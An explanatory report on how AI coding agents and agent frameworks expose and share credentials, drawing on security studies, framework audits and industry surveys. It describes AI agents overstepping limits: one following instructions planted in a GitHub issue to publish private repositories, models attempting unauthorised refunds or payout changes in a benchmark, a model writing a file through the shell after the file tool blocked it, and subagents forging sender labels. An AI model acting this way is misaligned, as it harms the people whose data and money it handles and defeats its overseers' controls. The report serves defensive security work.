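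Apiiro and Anthropic disagree about how the files become public. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, responded that the file is meant to stay local and that Claude Code tells Git, the version control program, to ignore it. He concluded that people must have created these files and checked them in by hand. But Claude Code adds the ignore instruction to the user's Git settings on one computer, so it isn't copied with the project to another machine, and it has no effect on a file already in the repository.

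Slashdot reports that Apiiro also traced 1,105 of the affected repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. This is good evidence that the agent often commits the file itself, although some of those users may have told it to commit everything in the folder. Cherny's explanation could still hold for many of the other repositories.

Cherny recommended auto mode, in which Claude Code decides whether most commands need approval. When a reader pointed out that auto mode can still prompt for approval of a sensitive command and save it, he called this a "good catch" and said the team would try to make auto mode catch such cases and add a basic built-in scan for secrets. Users had reported the problem as early as August 2025, but a bot closed that report after 60 days without activity.

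Lakera, which sells security products for AI systems, had looked for the same file in npm packages earlier in the year. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428. Thirty-three of the files, in 30 packages, contained live credentials. That is about one file in 13, compared with Apiiro's one in 93. People who publish packages may use credentials in commands more often than the average GitHub user, but the two companies may also have applied different criteria.

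UpGuard, another security company, collected 18,470 Claude configuration files from public repositories to study which permissions developers grant. In describing its method, the company wrote that such files contain no credentials, but if Apiiro's rate held for this collection, about 200 of the files did contain them.

### Keys that skills print

Agents can also leak credentials while they work, even when no one has saved them in a published file. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied this in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They took a stratified random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace, dividing the skills into groups and sampling at random from each.

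The researchers first searched each skill's code for secrets. They then ran skills in an isolated environment with fake credentials, watched where the credentials went, and compared this with what the developers had intended. Running the code has an advantage over reading it, because a skill that contains no secret can still mishandle the one its user supplies.

In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) had a total of 1,708 security issues. If the sample is representative, about 5,200 skills in the whole marketplace have such issues. Astrix's data can't be used for a similar estimate because they come from repositories with many stars, which are unlikely to be typical.

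Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the issues. A developer might print a script's settings, including the key, to check that they loaded. In an ordinary program, the output would appear on screen or in a log. Agent frameworks feed printed output back to the model, so the key becomes part of the conversation. From there it can reach the saved transcript, and Apiiro found secrets in transcripts that people had published on GitHub.

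Chen and colleagues judged 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately exploitable, mostly during routine use and without special privileges. After they notified the people responsible, the malicious skills in the sample disappeared, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a secret was written into the code. But developers often build new skills by copying old ones, and a copy can still contain a secret that the original author has removed. The researchers have released their data and detection software.

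### What a leaked key permits

A leak usually doesn't show whether the exposed credential permitted more than its task required. A scanner would count one secret whether the example company published a Stripe key that can only read invoices or one that controls the whole account.

Testing the keys is difficult. DSE Experts refused to try any of the keys it found because it considers using someone else's key unauthorised access. A test like GitGuardian's shows whether a service still accepts a key, but listing everything the key permits takes more requests, and some services provide no way to do it. A few types of credential hint at what they permit. Blanco (2026) notes in *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* that Apiiro's results included 122 service-role keys for the database platform Supabase, which open a database without any further step. The worst cases included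 the owner password of a medical-records database and a database vendor's own administrator key.

The type of credential a server accepts doesn't reliably indicate the credential's scope either. Astrix's 53% would include classic and fine-grained GitHub tokens, and a user who logs in through OAuth may have approved every permission on the list. Skverer hoped to learn which tools only read data and which can change it, because that would have helped show how much of a credential's authority a server gives an agent. But the language model couldn't reliably classify the tools from their READMEs, and he concluded that researchers would have to analyse the code.

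Public repositories also differ from the systems people run. Astrix weighted all servers equally, regardless of how many people used them. Private code may well be worse than public code, since GitGuardian found internal repositories about six times as likely to contain hard-coded secrets. Evidence from developers' own machines is rare, but a theft in 2025 provides some. According to Ganesan, attackers published malicious versions of the software package Nx, which collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, in part by using the AI agents installed there to search for them. The malicious versions could collect credentials that had never appeared on GitHub, though not all of the stolen credentials were necessarily for agents.

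A broad credential can also do harm without leaking. Ganesan describes another incident from 2025, in which an attacker planted instructions in a public GitHub issue. An agent connected to GitHub's tool server followed them, read its user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. He attributes the damage to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. A scan for leaked secrets would have found nothing, because the attacker never needed to see the token.

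## How agent frameworks give every agent the same credentials

The agent in that incident could read every private repository because its one token gave access to all of them. When a developer builds a team of agents, the whole team can easily end up sharing a token like that. Developers often build such teams with an agent framework, a software library that supplies the loop in which a model picks a tool, the program runs it and the result goes back to the model. LangGraph arranges agents and tools as steps in a graph, CrewAI organises agents into crews with roles, and AutoGen has agents exchange messages. With libraries like these, a team's agents and the functions they call can all run inside one program.

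### One client object behind every tool

Suppose the engineer in the example replaces her tool servers with ordinary Python functions and runs all four agents in one program. In simplified form, with made-up class names, the payment part might look like this:

```python
payments = PaymentClient(api_key=os.environ["PAYMENTS_API_KEY"])

def list_invoices(week):
    return payments.get("/invoices", week=week)

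def issue_refund(payment_id, amount):
    return payments.post("/refunds", payment=payment_id, amount=amount)

tools = [list_invoices, issue_refund]
coordinator = Agent("coordinator", tools=tools)
invoice_checker = Agent("invoice checker", tools=tools)
```

The first line runs once, at startup, and creates a client object that connects to Stripe and adds the key to every request. The two functions don't contain the key, but both refer to the client, so they can send requests with the key for as long as the program runs. The last two lines give the functions to the agents.

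Later, the invoice checker's model writes a tool call, which consists of a name and some arguments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traces what happens next in the source code of several frameworks. LangGraph finds the function with `tools_by_name.get(call["name"])` and runs it with the model's arguments. The older LangChain library, from the same company, does much the same with a table called `name_to_tool_map`. The function then calls the client, the client adds the key, and Stripe receives a valid request from the company's account. As with a shared tool server, Stripe can't tell from the request which agent made it.

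Programs normally create one client, which keeps the settings in one place and lets the program reuse its network connections. This is harmless in most software because the developer writes every call and decides when to issue a refund. In an agent, the model decides, possibly just after reading an invoice that a stranger wrote.

Delegation doesn't change the credential either. When the coordinator gives the invoice checker a job, it sends text, such as "list this week's invoices". The engineer chose the checker's tools, and the client they use, when she wrote the program. The coordinator can't give the checker a narrower credential because it doesn't pass on a credential at all.

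Keeping the tool servers would move the key into a separate process, but the agents would still share it.

### What a list of allowed tools limits

The engineer can give the two agents different tools. If she writes `tools=[list_invoices]` for the invoice checker and a planted instruction leads its model to request `issue_refund`, the lookup finds no such function. This one-line change stops the refund, but she might never learn that her invoice checker tried to issue one. Mellafe Zuvic found that LlamaIndex, a framework for agents that work with documents, returns a "tool not found" result to the model and doesn't treat the request as a security event.

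The list controls which functions the agent can call, but it doesn't change what the key permits. The invoice checker is limited only because its only function does one thing, and that limit can fail in several ways.

The simplest is a function that does too much. A developer who doesn't want to write a separate function for every operation might write a general one:

```python
def call_payment_service(method, path, data):
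    return payments.request(method, path, data)
```

An agent with only this tool has the key's full authority, because the model can fill in any operation. An agent with ten narrow functions instead may have far less authority.

The list also gives little protection if one of the agent's tools can run code. The example's code reader might have a shell to search the repository. Even though the code reader has no payment tools, a command run from that shell may be able to read the Stripe key in the program's environment, as the experiment on reading other processes' variables showed.

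Li and colleagues observed a similar bypass with files. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project's workspace, even in the permission mode that skips approvals, but in that mode the shell tool can write to the same place. When the researchers gave the task to a real model, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Requests to an internal network address can bypass checks in the same way. Gemini CLI's and Claude Code's web-fetching tools check the address, but shell commands don't. In both cases the check was part of one tool, so it didn't apply to the others.

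Even a narrow function leaves the arguments to the model. If the coordinator needs to issue refunds, `issue_refund` is on its list of tools, and the model chooses the payment and the amount. The framework can check that the amount is a number, but not that the customer is owed the money. Mellafe Zuvic calls the list of tools "capability gating" and distinguishes it from per-call authorization, which decides whether a particular call, with its particular arguments, should go ahead. Without per-call authorization, the model alone decides which payment to refund and how much.

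### Twelve pairs for three tasks

One way to see how far credentials spread is to count pairs of an agent and a credential it can use. The example team has four agents and three credentials. If the engineer puts every function in one list and gives the list to every agent, that makes 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The tasks need only three of them:

| | GitHub token | Stripe key | Slack token |
|---|---|---|---|
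| Coordinator | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Code reader | To read one repository | Not needed | Not needed |
| Invoice checker | Not needed | To read invoices | Not needed |
| Poster | Not needed | Not needed | To post in one channel |

The coordinator needs no credentials because it only hands out work, collects the results, and passes the code reader's list of finished features to the invoice checker as text.

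The surplus grows with the team. If a team has one coordinator and a separate service for each subagent, its *n* agents share *n* − 1 credentials, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) agent-credential pairs. The tasks require only *n* − 1 of these, one for each subagent, or one in *n*. A team of four needs 3 of its 12 pairs, and a team of ten would need 9 of its 90.

Separate tool lists can remove the nine unnecessary pairs in the example, provided that no agent can get the keys another way. The three remaining pairs still grant too much access, because each credential permits much more than the one job in the table. Narrower functions would keep most of this extra access from the models, but anyone who copied the credentials out of the program could use all of it.

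The count treats all pairs alike, but some matter more than others. Taking the Stripe key away from the code reader, which reads text that outsiders may have written, probably does more good than taking the Slack token away from the coordinator.

### The missing check on each call

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, published an audit of framework defaults in June 2026. It covers specific versions of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, a Stripe library of functions that let agents use its service. The audit examines whether each framework checks the concrete arguments of a tool call against a policy after the model writes the call and before the tool runs. It also examines whether the framework refuses the call if the arguments fail the check or the check itself breaks.

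None of the frameworks does this by default. They all limit which tools an agent has and usually check that arguments have the right form. LangChain also lets developers attach callbacks, functions that run at certain points in the process, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably block a call. LlamaIndex can wait for a person's approval if the tool's developer has written that step.

To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built two LangChain tools for a simulated merchant account, one that issues refunds and one that changes the bank account that receives the merchant's payouts. A fixed tool call, standing in for the output of a compromised model, was written to switch the payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call and the payout account changed in the simulation. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. The tests are solid evidence about the frameworks because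 they don't depend on any model's behaviour, but they don't show how often a model would write such a call.

The paper draws on a companion benchmark of 27 models, which measures how often a model attempts an unauthorised action after reading a planted instruction that presents the action as a necessary step in the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted it in 60.3% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 18.9%. Results varied widely within each group, and the cheaper group includes gpt-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular current model. The wording of the instruction also made a large difference. The model mistral-large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials with a crude version of the instruction and in 45.9% with the task-related version.

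One author wrote all the scenarios, each was a single exchange, and nothing left the test environment. The difference between the two groups is still a reason for caution about using cheap models to run subagents. If the framework runs every well-formed call it receives, the model's error rate is also the system's error rate for every tool on the list.

The Stripe Agent Toolkit is the most relevant of these projects to the example company. Developers can limit which actions it offers and give it one of Stripe's restricted keys. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency, customer, payment and redirect address the model chooses. Mellafe Zuvic points out that this doesn't authorize individual transactions, but leaves open what Stripe's remote tool server may check, because its code isn't public.

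Whether this matters depends on the agent's job. A read-only key would stop the invoice checker from issuing refunds, whatever the toolkit forwards. An agent whose job includes issuing refunds is harder to protect, because its key has to permit them. The company would have to enforce a rule such as "at most 50 dollars, and only to customers on this list" in its own program, between the model and the function.

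### Four threats and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examine the same defaults for teams of agents in *Delegation Without Trust*. They assume that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model writes, and ask whether the agent is still limited to what someone explicitly delegated to it. A framework that relies on the model's judgement fails this test, however good the model is.

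They consider four threats, which the example team can illustrate:

- **Confused deputy.** A line on an invoice persuades the coordinator to issue a refund with a tool it is allowed to use.
- **Token theft and replay.** An attacker copies the Stripe key and uses it from another machine.
- **Privilege escalation through prompt injection.** The invoice checker follows a planted instruction to use a tool, or request a permission, that its task doesn't require.
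- **Compromised subagent.** An attacker takes over the code reader, whose token reaches far more than the one repository it is supposed to read.

From these threats they derive eight requirements. They then grade LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13, AutoGen 0.7.5 and the July 2026 version of MCP's authorization rules on what each provides by default:

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP |
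|---|---|---|
| Each agent's authority traces back to a human's grant | No | Partly |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | No | No |
| A stolen credential doesn't work for another program | No | Partly |
| Credentials are short-lived | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation promptly reaches the systems that check access | No | Partly |
| A tamper-evident record links actions to delegations | No | No |
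| Software outside the model decides what is allowed | No | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi grade the three frameworks as vulnerable to all four threats. They grade MCP as vulnerable to three and partly protected against the fourth, token theft, mainly because each MCP token specifies the server it is for.

The evidence behind these grades differs from row to row. The researchers ran code only for LangGraph. They built a real LangGraph program, replaced the model with a script that requested tools outside the agent's task, and found that the tools ran. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that executes tools and found no authorization step. They graded MCP from its specification alone. The paper discloses these differences, including in the caption of its table of verdicts.

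The LangGraph result is consistent with tool lists limiting which tools an agent can call. LangGraph looks up each tool by name, so the script must have requested tools that the agent had but didn't need for its task. A shorter list would have stopped those calls.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a runtime to represent common practice. It gives the first agent one broad bearer credential, passes that credential unchanged to subagents and tools, and lets the model decide what is permitted. All four attacks succeed against it, which was almost inevitable because the researchers left out all eight protections. The runtime illustrates the problem, but it can't show how common the practice is.

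The verdict on token theft is a little unfair to the three frameworks. Whether a stolen Stripe key works on another machine depends on the kind of key and on what Stripe checks. LangGraph doesn't issue the key and couldn't make Stripe reject a copy. It would be more accurate to say that the frameworks don't protect against token theft than that they cause it.

MCP's grades also need some caution because the paper grades MCP again in a comparison of nine identity and authorization standards, and the two sets of grades don't fully agree. The first comparison gives MCP partial credit for automatic key changes and revocation, while the second treats both as outside MCP's scope. The second also gives partial credit for the record of actions, where the first gives none. That might just reflect the difference between what MCP can support and what it provides by default, but this doesn't explain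 the grades for key changes and revocation. Dantuluri and Sundi invite readers to check individual cells, and these are good ones to start with. Both comparisons find that MCP doesn't provide narrowing, which matters most here.

Real servers also may not follow the rules in a specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools with no authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Because the study measured running servers, it is better evidence about servers without authentication than a scan of configuration files.

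Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product that controls what agents and tools may do. The paper describes how LLM Shield meets the eight requirements and presents an authorization broker that the authors built to block the four threats. Their choice of requirements deserves some suspicion because they used the same requirements to judge other people's software and their employer's product. Their central finding about the frameworks is easier to trust, since anyone can look for an authorization step in open-source code, and Mellafe Zuvic had independently found none in LangGraph.

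CraftedSignal's *Unscoped API Keys in AI Agent Frameworks* gives a much larger number, but only secondhand. It reports that a March 2026 audit found that 93% of 30 agent projects relied solely on unscoped API keys. The audit appeared on the website of Grantex, which offers an authorization platform for agents.

### What a subagent inherits

The audits cover libraries that developers use to build agents. Finished products such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI can also start subagents, and Li and colleagues tested what those subagents are allowed to do.

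The researchers tested file permissions. Each of the three products has a workspace, the folder in which the agent is supposed to work, and permission modes that determine how freely it can act. The researchers tested a default mode, a mode for editing files and a mode that bypasses approvals. For each combination of product and mode, they checked whether the main agent and a subagent it started could each write a file outside the workspace. They ran each of the nine combinations five times, for a total of 45 runs.

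In all 45, the subagent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. Starting a subagent therefore wasn't a way around the parent's limits, but no subagent had less access than its parent either, even though a subagent by definition does only part of its parent's task. This would satisfy the rule from Otsuka and colleagues that permissions must never grow during delegation. That rule isn't enough by itself, because a chain in which every agent has full access also satisfies it.

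Five runs per combination is a small sample, but all nine combinations gave the same result, so it is unlikely that one product or mode accounts for it.

The experiment didn't give a subagent a service credential such as a Stripe key, so it is only an analogue for that case. The likely causes are similar, since the subagent runs under the same user account as its parent, much as the agents in a framework share one client. The possible fixes are different. The operating system on the engineer's machine can confine a process to one folder, and Codex CLI uses this kind of sandbox in its two stricter modes, but the engineer can change what a Stripe key permits only at Stripe.

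When a subagent finishes, the product returns its report to the parent's model with a label naming the sender. In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also had subagents write a false label into their own reports. Claude Code rewrote the forged label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a format that kept the forged label separate from the real one. In Codex CLI, the forged label was indistinguishable from a genuine one. The researchers didn't test whether this changed what the parent did next. If a coordinator held broad credentials and trusted some subagents more than others, a false label could let an attacker with no tools of its own use the coordinator's authority.

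### The frameworks' side

The frameworks' developers could fairly reply that they never promised to control access. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and they describe what they found as missing features rather than exploitable defects. Mellafe Zuvic also doesn't report the gaps as vulnerabilities, and treats checking each call as the job of the developer who builds an application with the framework.

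There are good reasons for this division of work. LangGraph's developers can't know which repository the example company's code reader needs or which customers are owed a refund, but the company does. A library also runs inside the application's process, where the rest of the code can usually bypass it. Web frameworks similarly help developers check who is logged in but leave them to decide which records each user may see.

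*What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* notes that LlamaIndex's security policy excludes prompt injection. The auditor considered that reasonable and didn't file the finding as a vulnerability. Maintainers do fix other security problems. They had accepted and patched six of the audit's 18 advisories, and seven were still going through disclosure. Some of the bugs involved credentials. For example, blocklists protected certain paths to a secret but missed parallel ones.

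Integrators can also add the missing check themselves. LangChain supports middleware that pauses the program until a person approves a call, and developers can put their own policy check in front of any function. Mellafe Zuvic wrote one called ScopeGate, which compares each call with a list of permitted tools, arguments and amounts, and the model can't change the list. ScopeGate blocked the same payout change that LangChain had carried out.

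Such checks are easy to get wrong. An early version of ScopeGate had a limit on amounts of money that accepted NaN ("not a number"). A comparison such as "is this greater than 100?" is false for NaN, so a check that refuses only larger amounts lets it through. Mellafe Zuvic found and fixed the mistake using 48 deliberately awkward test calls, which many application developers wouldn't have written.

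The example's engineer can do something simpler. A framework doesn't require all its tools to share a client, so she can create a restricted key at Stripe and build the invoice checker's function around that:

```python
invoice_reader = PaymentClient(api_key=os.environ["INVOICE_READ_KEY"])

def list_invoices(week):
    return invoice_reader.get("/invoices", week=week)

invoice_checker = Agent("invoice checker", tools=[list_invoices])
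```

This is hardly longer than the original. Stripe would now reject a refund request from the invoice checker, even if the engineer later gave the agent a function to send one. If no agent in the program needs the full key, she can delete it from the environment. If the coordinator does issue refunds, the more powerful key stays in the same process, and an agent with a shell might still find it there. To prevent that, she would have to run the coordinator where the other agents can't reach it.

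The argument for better defaults is that few people will set up separate credentials unless prompted. The frameworks already have a record of which agents exist and which tools each one has. They could prompt for a credential for each agent, or warn when several agents share a client that can move money, without any information about the company's customers. In the first example above, the program works, and nothing warns the engineer that she has given two agents control of the payment account.

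## What happens when many agents share one service account

Agents working for different people on different machines can share a credential if they reach an outside service through one hosted tool server that uses a single service account. The outside service then treats all their requests as coming from the same caller, whichever agent or person started them.

### How a hosted server ends up with one account

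Suppose the example company's payment tools prove popular. The engineer moves the payment tool server from her own machine to a hosted one, so that the sales and finance departments can connect their agents too. She does it like this:

1. She creates one account for the server at the payment service. Sales agents need to read invoices and finance agents need to issue refunds, so she gives the account both permissions.
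2. She puts the account's key in the hosted server's environment.
3. Employees connect their agents to the server, which asks them to log in.
4. When an agent sends a tool call, the server builds a new request to the payment service and attaches the account's key.

The employee's identity gets lost in step 4. The login was between the employee and the tool server, and no trace of it goes into the new request. (At Stripe, the server would have an API key on the company's account and not a service account of its own, but the effect is the same.)

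Agents often come to share a service account informally. Someone creates an account called "automation" for the first agent, and each new agent uses it because it already works.

There are decent reasons to share one account. Employees never handle the key, the engineer has only one secret to replace, and nobody has to set up an account for every agent. If twenty copies of the invoice checker share an account that can only read invoices, none of them has more access than it needs.

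When the callers' jobs need different permissions, the shared account must have at least all of them. Each caller's surplus is the set of permissions that only other callers need. When a caller with unusual needs leaves, the permissions added for it stay until someone remembers to remove them.

### The log names only the account

Now suppose the company finds a refund that nobody remembers ordering. With a shared account, the payment service's log might contain this line:

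```
2026-12-01T09:14:07Z account=payment-tools action=refund.create payment=P381 amount=420.00 result=ok
```

With an identifier for the agent and the user, it would look like this:

```
2026-12-01T09:14:07Z account=payment-tools agent=invoice-checker user=dana action=refund.create payment=P381 amount=420.00 result=ok
```

The first line shows what happened and when. The second also shows that a refund came from an agent that was only meant to read invoices, and whose session an investigator should look at next.

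If the tool server sends the `agent` field as a label, the payment service records whatever it receives, even if it is false. If each agent has its own credential, the service can fill in the field from the credential it has checked.

The tool server's own log can make up for some of this. It might show that Dana's agent called `issue_refund` a second earlier, and the investigator can match the two entries by time and amount, or by a request number if the server sends one. This only works for requests that went through the server. If someone copied the key and used it elsewhere, the payment service's log would have a line just like the first one, and the tool server's log would have nothing. (An entry with no counterpart is a good hint that somebody has stolen the key.)

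Agents that use a person's account cause a related problem, because their actions appear in the logs as that person's. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group report that AI assistants at some private equity firms log in to email and document systems as one of the partners to examine possible acquisitions, and that agents at some insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These are members' observations, and they don't include a count of how many firms do this.

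In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 68% of respondents couldn't "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from humans' (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*). The report's summary omits "very", which makes the result sound worse, since some of the 68% may be able to distinguish them fairly well. Of all respondents, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever initiated it, but only 25% agreed strongly.

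Sharing also makes misbehaviour harder to spot as it happens. The OpenID Foundation points out that rate limits and anomaly detection rely on each credential belonging to one actor with consistent habits. Fifty refunds in an hour would be alarming from the invoice checker, but could be routine for an account that the finance department also uses. An agent stuck in a loop can also use up the account's request quota and lock out the other agents.

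### Cutting off one agent stops all of them

Once the company suspects the invoice checker, the surest response is to disable the account or cancel its key. This also stops the sales and finance agents. The engineer then has to create a new key and give it to every program that needs it except the invoice checker.

Many companies would struggle to list those programs. Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives in 2026. Fewer than a quarter of the companies kept a list of the agents they run, and only 9% had a process for retiring one (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*).

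When agents share an account, cutting off one stops them all, so the disruption grows faster than the number of agents. Suppose a company runs *n* agents, and each has a probability *p* of needing to be cut off in a given year. The company can expect *np* cutoffs a year. If the agents share a credential, each cutoff stops all *n* of them, for an expected total of *n*²*p* stoppages, compared with *np* if each agent has its own. For ten agents with a 10% chance each, that is ten stoppages a year instead of one.

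This assumes that the company cancels the credential every time, but it might well hesitate. If stopping one agent that seems to be behaving oddly also means stopping all refunds, a manager may wait until she is sure something is wrong, and the agent keeps its access in the meantime.

The engineer has less disruptive options, but each has a drawback. She can have the tool server refuse calls from the invoice checker, which works if the server can tell its callers apart and nobody has copied the key. She can remove the account's permission to issue refunds, which doesn't affect sales but still stops finance from issuing them. Or she can shut down the machine the agent runs on, although a copied key would still work on other machines.

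Baron asked which of these methods companies use to limit an agent's access, and respondents could choose several:

| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Disable the identity the agent uses | 49% |
| Revoke its active session tokens | 49% |
| Shut down the environment it runs in | 42% |
| Block further activity through workflow automation | 37% |
| Remove or change access policies in real time | 33% |
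| Manual review and intervention only | 21% |
| No clear method | 7% |

Baron takes the 42% as a sign that many companies can't control access agent by agent. That may be right, but a company might disable an account and also shut down the machine just to be thorough. Only 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access.

### What a thief can reach

As with any bearer key, a thief who copies the shared key can bypass the tool server, along with its login and any spending limits in its code. Because the agents share one account, the thief gets every permission that any of them needed.

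When agents share a key, the most sensitive job it allows is only as safe as the least protected copy of that key. Suppose sales and finance run separate tool servers with the same key, which finance uses to issue refunds. An attacker who breaks into the sales server can issue refunds, even if sales never does and finance's own server is secure.

The Shai-Hulud worm used stolen credentials to spread in 2025 and 2026. According to Ganesan, it stole developers' tokens for GitHub and the package registry npm, then published copies of itself inside packages the victims maintained. He blames long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. The worm first had to run on a developer's machine, but the tokens then let it spread from one victim to many packages. If each token had been limited to one package, each theft would have exposed only that package, though the worm could still have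 spread through it.

### The tool server as a confused deputy

A shared server can also let people exceed their authority without stealing anything. Suppose Dana, who works in sales, has her own login to the payment service that lets her view invoices but not issue refunds. The hosted server offers tools for both to everyone who connects.

1. Dana's agent calls `issue_refund`. Perhaps she asked it to, or perhaps it read a planted instruction on an invoice.
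2. The server checks that Dana has logged in, and she has.
3. The server sends the payment service a refund request with its own key.
4. The payment service checks whether the server's account may issue refunds, and it may.

Both checks pass, and the refund goes through. The payment service would have refused the same request from Dana herself, but it checked only the server. This makes the server a confused deputy. It can happen without an obvious mistake by the server's developer, and the attacker doesn't have to fool a model, since Dana could simply ask for the refund.

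A shared service account can expose private data even if its access is read-only. If a document server uses an account that can open every file in the company, anyone who can log in to the server may be able to get a summary of the salary list.

A login doesn't solve this, because it only establishes who the caller is. The server also has to check what that person may do:

```python
def issue_refund(caller, payment_id, amount):
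    if not may_refund(caller, payment_id, amount):
        raise PermissionError("caller may not issue this refund")
    return payments.post("/refunds", payment=payment_id, amount=amount)
```

The difficult part is `may_refund`, because the company now has to keep a second copy of the payment service's rules about which employees can issue refunds, this one in the tool server. When Dana moves to finance, somebody has to update both copies. If they differ, the tool server's copy applies to everyone who uses an agent.

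Longer chains make the check even harder. The OpenID Foundation notes that agents which call each other often rely only on the security of the connection. The receiving agent can then be confident that a message came from another of the company's machines, but it can't reliably tell which person or agent made the original request. An attacker who takes over one agent in the chain can pose as others.

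The company could instead limit each agent to the permissions of the person it is working for. In Baron's survey, 23% said they typically determine an agent's access this way, compared with 18% who use the agent's own permissions and 11% who rely on a shared account. This rule would stop Dana's refund if it were applied to every call. It wouldn't achieve least privilege, though, because an agent that only needs to read one invoice for the head of finance could also do everything else she can.

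### How common sharing is

Results from several surveys on whether companies' agents share credentials range from 3% to 69%, largely because the questions differ. Most of the surveys come from vendors that sell a fix for the problem.

The highest figure is from a June 2026 survey by the technology news outlet VentureBeat, covering 107 organisations that had more than 100 employees and chose to take part. According to VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, 32% gave every agent its own identity with limited permissions, and 69% had some sharing among their agents. The 32% is probably too high. It corresponds to about 34 organisations, but when VentureBeat compares organisations with and without sharing, it counts only 22 in which every agent had its own identity. Respondents could pick more than one answer, and the other dozen or so seem to have also said that some agents shared. Without them,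 the share falls to 21%.

Baron's January 2026 survey had 228 respondents who work in IT and security. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. Respondents could again choose several answers. 43% said that their agents used shared or generic service accounts, 36% that agents had dedicated identities, and 31% that agents worked under a human's identity. The most common answer, at 52%, was an application or workload identity, which belongs to a piece of software. Each agent could have its own such identity, or ten agents in one application could share one, so the true amount of sharing could be well above 43%.

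In Postman's much larger survey, three in ten respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other API client, and about a third of the companies gave each agent its own identity. About four in ten hadn't worked out how to handle credentials and identity for agents.

Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for organisations whose agents use shared API keys, but this figure needs more caution. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, defines it more narrowly, as the share of technical teams that rely on shared keys when agents authenticate to each other. These agents could still have separate keys at Stripe.

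The figure's origin is also somewhat unclear. The Nexus Guard credits AGAT Software and mentions a sample of over 900. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* describes a survey that fits this sample, of 919 executives and practitioners, but attributes it to Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Both accounts also report that 82% of executives trust their existing policies to prevent unauthorised actions. But a Gravitee press release (2026) gives a sample of 750 chief technology officers and vice presidents, so the company may have run two polls.

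Cequence Security and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* appears to cover the same study, since the two articles share a quotation. The SecureWorld article reports that 54.5% require unique identities for agents and enforce the requirement, 32.2% have the requirement but enforce it inconsistently, and only 3% acknowledge that agents share or inherit credentials.

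| Survey | Respondents | Company behind it | Sharing | Own identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | 107 | VentureBeat | 69% have some | 32% for every agent |
| Baron | 228 | Aembit | 43% use shared service accounts | 36% use dedicated identities |
| Pogorelec | Nearly 9,000 | Postman | About 30% use ordinary API-client credentials | About a third |
| The Nexus Guard | Over 900 | Gravitee, apparently | 45.6% share keys between agents | 21.9% |
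| SecureWorld | 202, apparently | Cequence Security | 3% | 54.5% require and enforce them |

The 3% and 69% figures may conflict less than they seem to. VentureBeat's figure includes any organisation where even some agents share. In the Cequence study, nearly a third chose the middle answer, which could include companies that have a rule against sharing but often ignore it.

The Cequence study also shows that people's confidence is weak evidence that their agents' access is limited. TechFinitive reports that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% gave agents the least privilege they needed. At least 61% were therefore confident without applying least privilege. Some people may also not know how their agents' access is managed, since a third of respondents in Baron's survey were unsure how often their agents' credentials changed.

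An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 44% "use or plan to use" static API keys for agents. That figure combines current and planned use, so it doesn't show how many were using them at the time.

Surveys like these can establish that sharing is common, since people have little reason to invent a weakness in their own company's security, but they are a poor guide to exactly how common it is. Random sampling error alone would be about 9 percentage points either way for VentureBeat's 32%, and the sample wasn't random. The surveys also count companies rather than agents, so a company with two agents on a shared key counts as much as a company with two thousand. They don't show how broad the shared credentials are, either.

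Companies with few agents have little opportunity to share credentials among them, which affects comparisons between companies. Postman found that 43.2% of companies that design their APIs before the surrounding software let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of those that don't work this way at all. The first group was better organised in most respects; for example, it was more likely to give every agent its own identity. Pogorelec attributes the difference in sharing to the number of agents the companies run. Postman cautions that this is only a correlation, and that executives are overrepresented in the first group and may not know what their teams do day to day.

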